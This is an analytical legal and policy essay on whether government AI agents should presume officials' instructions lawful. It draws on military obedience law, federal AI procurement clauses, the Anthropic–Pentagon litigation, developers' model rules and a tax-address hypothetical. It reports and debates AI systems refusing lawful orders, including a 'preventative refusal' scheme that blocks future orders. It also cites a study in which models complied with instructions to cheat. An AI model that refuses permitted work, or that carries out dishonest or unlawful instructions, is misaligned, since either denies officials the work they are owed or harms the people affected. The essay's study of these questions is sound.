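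The Australian wording differs from the American in one way that could matter for AI. The American test is what a person of ordinary sense would have known, and Ghiotto reports that military courts apply it without considering how intelligent the defendant was. The Australian test is what could reasonably be expected of the person who received the order, and Walker-Munro thinks that person's rank and experience should count. A military lawyer might then lose the protection in a case where a private would keep it. A similar standard would be strict for an AI agent that can search the whole tax code in seconds. Walker-Munro is concerned with soldiers who act on a machine's advice, and does not propose applying such a standard to AI agents.

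German soldiers have wider grounds for refusal. They need not carry out an order that violates human dignity or is of no use to the service. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compare two officers who thought the Iraq war was illegal. Ehren Watada, an American lieutenant, refused to deploy in 2006. No court accepted his argument about the war, and he left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major refused to work on an information technology project that might have supported the war. In 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him because the constitution protects freedom of conscience, and he was entitled to a different assignment.

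Most of that extra freedom to refuse orders would be irrelevant to an AI agent. Grimal and Pollard list three reasons for refusing an order: to prevent a wrong, to follow one's conscience and to avoid harm to oneself. They think arguably only the first applies to a machine.

### Whose reading of the law counts

Civilian employees do not normally face a court-martial, and federal law forbids agencies from punishing them for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed in February 2025, addresses disagreements about what the law requires by making the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General controlling for executive branch employees in their official work. Employees may not present a conflicting interpretation as the government's position without permission.

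Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform* concludes that for the armed forces, the law is now whatever the President and the Attorney General say it is. This overstates the executive order's effect, because an executive order cannot amend a statute, and judges still decide legal questions for themselves, as *Loper Bright* confirmed. The order determines whose legal opinion an employee must follow, but it does not create a presumption that any particular instruction is lawful. The official who wants the 40,000 addresses is neither the President nor the Attorney General, so the order gives that official's view of tax law no special weight.

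The government worked much this way before 2025. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes legal opinions for the executive branch. Ghiotto quotes the law professor Emily Berman, who describes these opinions as "the law of the executive branch" unless the President or the Attorney General overrules them. He thinks the office tends to find a justification for whatever a president wants to do, and that its opinion then gives an order a "gloss of lawfulness" that lower-ranking officers find hard to question. He suggests that if a legal opinion supported it, even a president's order for a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a political rival might not seem manifestly illegal to the people who receive it. That may be too pessimistic about an assassination, but it is quite realistic to expect a legal opinion to have this effect on a request for data.

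Executive Order 14215 applies to employees, not AI systems, but it could affect an AI system indirectly because the people who set it up and give it instructions must follow the controlling opinions. If the Attorney General had written that tax law allows disclosing the addresses, the agency could tell its agent to treat that opinion as outranking the agency lawyer's memo. Without such an opinion, the order would give the agent no reason to discount the memo. The agent might not be able to tell whether such an opinion existed, since the Office of Legal Counsel does not publish all its opinions.

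Ranking legal opinions by seniority also does not help when a court has already ruled. In *J.G.G.*, it would have placed the advice to go ahead with the transfer above the warning about contempt.

### The dispute over illegal orders

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, released a video urging service members to disobey illegal orders. "You can refuse illegal orders," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. The six did not specify which orders they meant, Good Morning America reported. President Trump accused them of seditious conspiracy and called for their arrest.

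Ten days later, news organizations reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered "kill them all" during the first American strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, which left two survivors in the water. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026), a retired Army lawyer, argues that if Hegseth gave that order, the admiral in charge should have disobeyed it. This would be an easy case, because the Law of War Manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Maurer finds it much harder to say what a drone operator should do if ordered to strike such a boat in the first place. Most expert commentators think the strikes are illegal, but the operator could not learn that from the Manual for Courts-Martial's description of a lawful order.

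Hegseth called Kelly's statements seditious and began a review that could have reduced Kelly's retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued, and in February 2026 Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, blocked the punishment. According to Law & Crime, Leon agreed that Kelly had simply stated established military law. The government appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that two of the three judges at the May argument seemed likely to side with Kelly. The lawsuit concerns the free speech of retired officers, so it does little to settle which orders are illegal. The government argued that Kelly had encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders, not that troops must obey illegal ones.

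Kelly also said in the video that the law on illegal orders is clear. Maurer disagrees, because military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order. He wants Congress to adopt one that would cover, among other things, orders to break any federal or state law and orders that exceed the superior's authority. He would keep the inference of lawfulness, but a subordinate could no longer base it solely on the superior's rank, the routine nature of the task or trust in the superior's judgment. Under such a rule, an AI agent could not accept the address request just because a senior official had sent it or because the agent had handled a hundred similar requests.

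Part of Maurer's definition goes too far. Under it, an order would be unlawful unless it were "clear, specific, and narrowly drawn" to achieve a valid military purpose, and failing to disobey an unlawful order would become an offense. Ordinary orders are often vague, so soldiers could commit an offense by following one. Maurer also quotes a rival view from Eugene Fidell, an editor of the Orders Project's sourcebook, who wrote in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be. Fidell advised soldiers with serious doubts to ask a military lawyer unless they had to act at once. Maurer would require commanders to seek such advice when they are substantially uncertain and have a practicable way to get it. This is sensible, and an AI agent with no urgent deadline could do it easily. But the value of the advice depends on the lawyers' independence, and Maurer notes that Hegseth fired the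 Army's and Air Force's top lawyers in February 2025.

Nohle, in *Reforming Military Obedience*, would go further and let soldiers refuse any order they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds the legal powers of the person who gave it. This would include orders to take part in a war of aggression or one the President started without the approval the Constitution requires. A court would then have to consider the kind of argument New and Watada made about their deployments. Nohle does not expect many refusals, because research shows people tend to obey too readily even when the law does not require it. That research is about people, and an AI agent might refuse much more often or hardly ever, depending on how its developer trained it.

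### Should robots refuse orders?

Grimal and Pollard, writing in 2021, considered a machine that receives an order in war. The law of armed conflict obliges commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. If AI systems can check an attack more reliably than people can, Grimal and Pollard argue, commanders will have to use them and respect their refusals. Soldiers who suspect that an order is illegal may still obey it out of loyalty or fear of punishment, and a machine would not be under that pressure. They want the system to behave like a military lawyer, checking each order in stages:

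1. The system confirms that the order is authentic.
2. It checks whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. It repeats these checks for as long as the operation lasts.
3. It compares the order with treaties, the customs of war and the military's own manuals, and looks for signs of an improper motive such as revenge.
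4. It lets the order go ahead or refuses it.

The system could refuse in three ways. In a "passive" refusal, it notifies the person who gave the order of the problem and allows a similar order. In an "active" refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still accepts similar ones. In a "preventative" refusal, it also blocks similar future orders. In Grimal and Pollard's example, a fighter pilot decides to fire at an enemy aircraft without realizing that the debris could hit friendly troops below. The system might have information about the troops and refuse.

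Under Grimal and Pollard's scheme, even an authentic order has to pass every legal check, whereas an American soldier may presume it lawful. The system would also reject some lawful orders that showed signs of human error. This goes further than law-following AI, the idea of an agent that refuses to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistakes. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. This is a serious problem for their argument, because an error in a widely used AI system could affect every unit that relied on it.

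A civilian agency could still borrow from the scheme. The tax agency's agent could confirm who sent the request, check it against the tax code and the agency's rules, and tell the official what was missing. The official could then send a better request, much as in a passive refusal. Preventative refusal would be harder to justify because it would let software control what officials may ask for in the future, a power no private has over a general.

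Even an agent that checked every legal point would have to take some facts on trust. In Grimal and Pollard's scheme, a false intelligence report about a target could pass every stage. The tax agency's agent could read every exception to tax secrecy and still not know whether the investigation named in the request was real.

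## What contracts, directives and developers tell government AI to assume

A government AI system's starting assumptions come from the contract under which an agency bought it, the directives that bind the agency's officials, and the training its developer gave it. Officials and companies rewrote many of these texts in 2026.

### What "any lawful use" leaves open

A contract that permits "any lawful use" limits the government to what the law allows. If the official's request for 40,000 addresses breaks tax law, it also falls outside the contract, but someone has to notice the breach. The taxpayers on the list do not know about the request. The developer normally cannot see it, because agencies do not let a software company's staff read confidential files. An agency lawyer might stop the disclosure in time if someone consulted one. A court could rule on it, but probably only after it had happened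 and someone had found out and sued.

That leaves the official who sent the instruction and the agent that received it. If the agent's designers have told it not to consider legality, the official's view prevails. The clause then works as a presumption of legality, one stronger than the presumption of regularity, which a challenger can try to rebut. The tax agency's agent might have contrary evidence in the agency lawyer's memo but no permission to act on it.

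The clause permits the government to use a system for lawful purposes, but it does not instruct the system to assume that every purpose is lawful, so an agent could refuse an illegal request without putting its developer in breach. Requests of doubtful legality are harder, because refusing one that turns out to be lawful denies the government a use it paid for.

### The Pentagon's January memorandum

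Defense Secretary Hegseth made the phrase official policy on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, is mostly about speed. It includes plans to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models, and to develop agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

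Near the end, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a developer's list of things its customers may not do with a model. He gave the official in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services.

Hegseth targeted the developers' rules and did not ask for models that would carry out illegal orders. But he did not say who should judge legality, and his other instructions favor acting quickly over checking. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and set up a board that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute.

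His rules on data come closest to the tax agency's problem. The department's AI office may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", subject to security guidelines. An office that refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary, whether its objection is bureaucratic or legal. An agent configured to follow the same approach would hand over the addresses and leave any objection to someone else.

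### The civilian procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed similar terms for civilian agencies in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses based on" the vendor's "discretionary policies".

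Much depends on what counts as "discretionary". A company's ban on writing campaign speeches is plainly a policy it chose. If a statute forbids disclosing tax records, a model that refuses to disclose them is arguably applying the law, not the company's discretion. But usually no statute required the company to train the model to refuse illegal requests, so a contracting officer who wanted the addresses could argue that this training was a discretionary policy too.

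The draft was also unclear about what a vendor would have to change. GSA wrote that the ban on refusals did not require a company to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. Since many refusals come from training, a company could remove its added filters and instructions and still deliver a model that refused. The draft also required vendors to keep getting better at detecting and reducing "illegal or prohibited content". A vendor could therefore have faced complaints whether its model refused a doubtful request or complied with it.

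Two other requirements would have affected anyone trying to check legality. GSA wanted "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning a vendor's staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This protects taxpayers' privacy, but it would have kept the vendor from telling whether most uses were lawful. GSA also wanted systems to keep a summary of their intermediate steps, decisions and sources. An investigator could use this log to check whether the tax agency's agent had read the lawyer's memo before it sent the addresses.

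Industry objected to the draft, and GSA published a revision in June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision dropped the government's license to use the system for any lawful purpose and limited use to the purposes and scope of work set out in the contract or order. This would help with the address request, because the scope of a contract is much easier to check than the exceptions to tax secrecy. If the agency had bought its agent to answer taxpayers' letters, matching names for an investigation would fall outside the order, whether or not tax law allowed it. But a broadly worded order, such as one for "data analysis in support of agency operations", would rule out almost nothing.

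GSA issued the final clause in the autumn as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its procurement regulations before it completes a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

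According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products built on large language models, and it overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. A developer therefore cannot use its usual terms of service to forbid something the clause allows. The government may stop using a model at any time. Wiley also reports that the vendor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. GSA evidently expects the models it buys to have some constraints and regards their loss as a problem.

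### The June national security memorandum

President Trump's directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further than "any lawful use" in one respect, though it does not use that phrase. Trump ordered the agencies to use their contracts, among other tools, to ensure that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system their personnel depend on. He also barred companies from disabling or degrading such a system, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval.

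Trump was probably thinking of a company that switches off its product during a war. Read literally, the order might also cover a model whose developer trained it to refuse some instructions. The developer does nothing at the time of the refusal, but its earlier training of the model is why the government cannot complete the task.

Other passages support the opposite reading. Trump told the agencies to make sure their AI systems comply with applicable laws, and barred them from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". He defined the chain of command as the succession of people through which authority is exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". By that definition, an order with an unlawful objective falls outside the chain of command, and an agent that declined it would not be defying anyone's authority. The wording supports this reading, though a definitions section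 alone would be a weak basis for a legal case.

Trump's memorandum is clearer than the contracts about who answers for legality. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for respecting privacy and civil liberties, and they must in turn follow the President's and the Attorney General's readings of the law under Executive Order 14215. People outside the government cannot enforce these promises in court, because the memorandum includes the usual statement that it creates no enforceable rights. However, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

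The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* links this threat to the government's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. During contract negotiations in February 2026, the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions.

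Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement that month. He argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could now assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life. He also thought current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight.

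The department replied that it had no interest in doing either, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. It objected to a company having a veto. According to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical case for this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), citing the "operational uncertainty" that results when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. The two sides had recently disagreed about whether the prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas, so the concern was not purely hypothetical.

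Both arguments have some force, but they are mostly about lawful uses. Anthropic wanted to rule out two kinds of work even where a court might allow them. The department could have won the whole argument and still accepted a model that refused illegal orders. But the disagreement about surveillance did involve the meaning of "lawful". If officials believe that mass surveillance is illegal but that analyzing purchased location data is not surveillance, their promise to obey the law does not protect the people whose data they buy.

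OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within a day of the final break with Anthropic, and published some of the language. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Intelligence work that involves private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and several named statutes and orders. In early March, after public criticism, the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

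The weapons term mostly repeats rules the department already had to follow, some of which are its own policies. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. The surveillance term is more useful because it specifically covers purchased data, one of Amodei's main worries. Its weak point is the word "intentional", because finding a breach requires establishing why officials ran a search, and courts have been slowest to examine officials' motives.

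OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach than a vendor with only an "any lawful use" clause. It said that it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep control of its safety software, and involve employees with security clearances. These practical protections still depend on employees who may see only part of an operation and must decide whether to challenge a customer at war.

### The courts' rulings on Anthropic

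On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

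In the first ruling, on March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which blocked the government's actions while the case before her continued. In April, three appeals judges refused to suspend the designation before them while that case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active war. Because they were deciding who would suffer more from waiting, and agreed to hear the case quickly, their order is weak evidence of what they thought about the government's reasons.

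Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, after the government had submitted the documents behind its actions. "The record is slim," she wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, a law firm analysis by Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), reports her finding that the whole justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Michael had assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

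Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing the government. She also doubted that they really feared sabotage, since the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair hearing, and exceeded the statute. She canceled the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company, but left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

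A month later, the appeals judges upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic built into the model had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

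Neither court based its ruling on the presumption of regularity. Both considered a related idea, the deference that judges owe the government on national security. Lin accepted that she owed it, then compared the official explanation with what officials had said and done at the time. The Supreme Court examined the citizenship question in the census case in essentially the same way, and Lin's objection to a justification written afterward echoes *Overton Park*. Before either final ruling, the commentary *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) had urged courts to separate genuine security judgments from pretextual ones in this dispute.

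The two decisions are legally compatible because they concern different designations under different statutes, but their accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile. Lin's account is more persuasive because she relied on the timing of the memorandum and the government's own concessions. Katsas was right that a military has a sensible reason not to depend on a tool if it cannot predict when the tool will refuse, but Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. That reason alone does not show that a company that openly announces its restrictions is the kind of threat Congress had in mind. The statute defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a system to disrupt it. Katsas's side can point to the broad words "otherwise manipulate".

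Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had explained which threats it was worried about. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published in November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

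If the panel's decision stands, it could discourage developers from building models that refuse illegal instructions. Katsas was writing about restrictions that Anthropic chose, and a model that refused only illegal tasks would still allow the military every lawful use. But a model will sometimes be wrong about the law, and to the user a mistaken refusal looks much like the refusals Katsas described. A developer that wants to keep its government customers would have a reason to make refusals rare and predictable, and the easiest way is to have the model accept an official's word that a task is lawful.

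### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish general rules for their models, and these contain something close to a presumption of good faith. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit opinion quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, describing it as "a set of normative principles, like balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance".

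The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 distinguishes operators, the organizations that build products with Claude, from users, the people who type into those products. In the tax example, the agency is the operator and the official is a user. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer. It should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even if the operator gives none. Claude should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do, and it should refuse some instructions whatever the reason given.

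Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message, and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. For the address request, Claude would imagine a thousand officials who ask for taxpayers' addresses in connection with an investigation. Most probably have a proper purpose, but a few do not, and each of those could expose 40,000 people. This exercise is reasonable for setting a starting assumption, but it gives little guidance once Claude has found a memo about this particular request.

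The constitution is firmer about abuses of power. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. When Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should generally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so an agency should not assume that every version of Claude follows these rules.

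OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025. It ranks instructions in what OpenAI also calls a chain of command, with the company's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Models should assume that people have good intentions. They must not engage in illegal activity, and they should refuse to help with illicit behavior. If a user reveals a harmful purpose, the model should decline even a request that would otherwise be harmless. OpenAI also lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate.

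Both companies thus have their models trust an instruction at first and withdraw that trust when something suggests harm, though they differ in emphasis. Anthropic makes the amount of trust depend on what could go wrong and treats legality as one consideration among several. OpenAI has a more absolute rule against illegal acts, which is easier to state but doesn't guide the model until it has concluded that an act is illegal.

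Suppose the tax agency's agent has read the lawyer's memo. Under Anthropic's approach, the number of people affected and the difficulty of undoing a disclosure would count against going ahead, even if the lawyer might be mistaken. Under OpenAI's approach, the agent would first have to judge whether the lawyer was right. Neither company sets a standard of proof comparable to "clear evidence" or "more likely than not", or explains whether an official's assurance that a task is lawful should outweigh a document that contradicts it. An agency could address both points in its instructions to the system, and those rules might matter more than the developer's.

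### How models respond to improper instructions

Written rules are only a rough guide to what a model will do, and there is little public evidence about how models respond to illegal instructions from officials. The most relevant controlled experiment tested dishonest instructions from ordinary people. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants delegate a task in which reporting higher die rolls earned more money. The researchers gave the same instructions to human agents and several language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models usually complied, while fewer than half of the human agents did. The models were also more compliant than people in a second task, reporting income for tax.

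When Köbis and colleagues then added warnings, an explicit ban on cheating in the particular task worked better than a general reminder to be ethical, though it did not stop every model. This suggests that an agency that wants its agent to refuse unlawful disclosures should name the relevant tax rule in the agent's instructions rather than just tell it to obey the law. The study tested models that are now well out of date, with very small stakes and no government officials, so its compliance rates should not be applied to a current agent.

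The refusals that the appeals judges cited against Anthropic come from real government work, but they don't measure how reliably Claude refuses unlawful instructions. Claude's restrictions cover many things besides illegality, including dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, that a government laboratory may study lawfully. A model could often refuse such work and still hand over the addresses whenever asked.

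An agency could test its own agent fairly cheaply. It would give the agent the address request many times, varying the official's rank, the reason given, and whether the lawyer's memo is in the files. It would also need to include lawful requests that look suspicious, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

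## Whether the reasons for presuming legality hold for AI

An agency that tests its agent this way still has to decide which answers are right. If the agent matches the 40,000 names despite the lawyer's memo, that could be a failure or proper deference, depending on why the agent should presume legality.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave an influential account of what can justify a presumption in *On Presumption* (1983). She described it as a rule for how to proceed when people must act before they know the facts. They don't have to believe what they presume, so a judge who presumes a defendant innocent may privately suspect guilt. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, similarly describes the presumptions that courts use as practical instructions. The tax agency's agent would need a policy for what to do while it was unsure whether the address request was legal,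 but it would not need to conclude that the request was legal.

Ullmann-Margalit thought three kinds of reason could support presuming one thing rather than its opposite. One is likelihood, since the presumed fact may usually be true. Another is the harm an error would do. The presumption of innocence makes sense even if most defendants are guilty, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The last is procedural, because somebody has to decide and a fixed starting point keeps the decision from stalling. In Crummey's everyday example, if a friend doesn't turn up for coffee, you should presume that they forgot, not that they meant to humiliate you. That presumption draws on likelihood and probably on the harm of error too.

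The web page *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability* reproduces a passage from 2000 in which Ullmann-Margalit explained that defending a presumption means showing that it leads to better results in the long run than either the opposite presumption or weighing each case separately. Weighing each case is more realistic for an AI agent than for a soldier under fire, because the agent can read the relevant law in seconds. This weakens the procedural reason for presuming legality, though only for questions that reading the law can answer.

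### Most official instructions are lawful

Agencies mostly give routine instructions. A welfare office's agent might receive thousands of instructions a week to sort files, draft letters and check arithmetic, and hardly any would raise a legal question. If the agent questioned each one, its users would soon stop reading its warnings.

But the likelihood that an instruction is lawful has to be weighed against the harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that an instruction is unlawful, *H* the harm from carrying out an unlawful one, and *D* the harm from delaying a lawful one. If a check would give the right answer, it is worth making when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*). Suppose that wrongly disclosing 40,000 addresses is 200 times as bad as delaying a proper investigation by a day. The agent should then check whenever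 the chance of illegality is above about 0.5 percent, so it should not presume such requests lawful even if 99 percent of them are.

The rate of unlawful instructions might also change once agencies start using AI agents. If employees sometimes object to legally doubtful requests and the agent never does, officials have a reason to send those requests to the agent. Figures from when employees did the work would then understate how often the agent's instructions are unlawful.

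### Officials know facts that the agent lacks

Justice Story gave the classic defense of this premise in *Martin v. Mott*, warning that the evidence behind a call to arms might have to stay secret. The tax official may know that a court has approved the investigation, or that the lawyer withdrew the memo last week, while an agent sees only the files it is given. An agent that always believed documents over officials would also be easy to sabotage, because anyone who could add a false memo to the files could stop its work.

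This is a good reason to trust officials about facts, as courts already do. It is a weaker reason to trust them about law, since everyone can read the same tax code. When the agent lacks facts, it also has a reason to ask for them. If it asks which exception to tax secrecy applies and the official answers that a judge signed an order on March 3, the agent may be able to check that specific claim, and an investigator could later compare it with the truth.

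Officials don't always know more than the AI agent they instruct, either. An agent that has read a whole case file may know more about it than a supervisor who has read only a summary. The premise that officials know more is strongest for urgent decisions based on secret intelligence and weakest for requests about records the agent itself holds.

### Officials answer to voters and courts

There is a serious democratic argument for Defense Secretary Hegseth's claim that only the Pentagon can set the rules for its use of AI. Voters can replace a president, Congress can question a cabinet secretary, and judges can overrule both, but nobody elected the engineers who trained the model. If one company sold the same model to 30 agencies, its reading of the law would affect all of them. An office can work around a single clerk who refuses an instruction, but if it has replaced its clerks with one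 model, a refusal stops all of their work at once.

However, voters also elect Congress, and Congress made tax returns confidential. An official who breaks that statute is not acting more democratically than an agent that declines to help. The official who types the instruction may also be junior and unknown to voters. An agent that treats every instruction as lawful settles doubtful cases in that person's favor, and someone at the vendor or the agency chose to configure it that way.

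Declining an instruction is also different from ruling on its legality. The official can still ask the agency's lawyers for a written opinion or have employees match the names by hand, and in either case a named person is responsible for the decision. The agent's refusal is therefore compatible with democratic control, but only if the agency keeps enough staff to do the work and the agent refers the question to someone with authority to answer it. Without those conditions, Hegseth's objection to a company's veto is hard to dismiss.

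### Courts can correct mistakes later

American law often requires people to obey a government demand first and challenge it later. Taxpayers, for example, usually have to pay a disputed bill before they can challenge it in an ordinary federal court. Judges hear from both sides and can order the government to produce documents, so they are better placed to find a mistake than an AI agent that has read one agency's files. On this view, the agent should follow its instructions and leave questions of legality to the courts.

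But the people on the address list would probably never know to sue, and a judge could not undo the disclosure of their addresses. The agent's mistake would resemble the removals to El Salvador, where the harm was hard to undo by the time a judge could act, more than an overpaid tax bill.

Money is easier to return than information or liberty, but recent lawsuits over federal grants have gone slowly. In 2025 the Trump administration froze thousands of grants funded under two Biden-era laws. A federal appeals court ruled against the freeze in August 2026, but said it could not force agencies to pay out the money (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). In another case, the federal appeals court in Washington lifted a judge's block on a broader pause in grants and loans. The case had become moot because the White House budget office had withdrawn the memo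 ordering the pause (Law360, *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*). In Massachusetts, a judge ruled that the government could not cancel grants solely because the President's priorities had changed. She later refused to suspend her ruling and criticized the government for deliberately slowing the case down (Law360, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*).

A worse problem arises if the agent presumes legality and the court then presumes regularity. Suppose the agent matches the names because it assumes that the official checked the law and the facts. A taxpayer learns of this and sues. The government gives the judge a signed request, a stated purpose, and a log showing that the agent finished the task without objection. The judge will still decide what the tax statute means. But whether an exception applies may depend on whether the investigation was real,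 and the judge may presume that it was. The agent and the judge will then both have relied on the official without checking whether the investigation was real.

The agent's silence also makes the court's presumption harder to rebut. Before 2025, several successful challengers relied on objections from an agency's own staff. An agent that never objects creates no such evidence, and a judge might take a log without objections as a sign of an orderly process. It would help if courts adopted Gavoor and Platt's view that they should not presume an AI's acts regular. The agent could also record its doubts even when it goes ahead, although the record is useful only if a challenger eventually sees it.

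### The humanities grants

Officials' use of ChatGPT at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, led to the most detailed ruling so far on a language model's part in an unlawful government decision. In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH employees had rated their grants for such connections, but two young members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what they did.

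Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants that the employees had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

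ChatGPT answered that a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes related to DEI. It gave the same answer for a study of ancient writings attributed to Moses and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for one for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied it. That is possible, but ChatGPT did not always answer yes, and the words "at all" in the question meant that even a weak connection counted.

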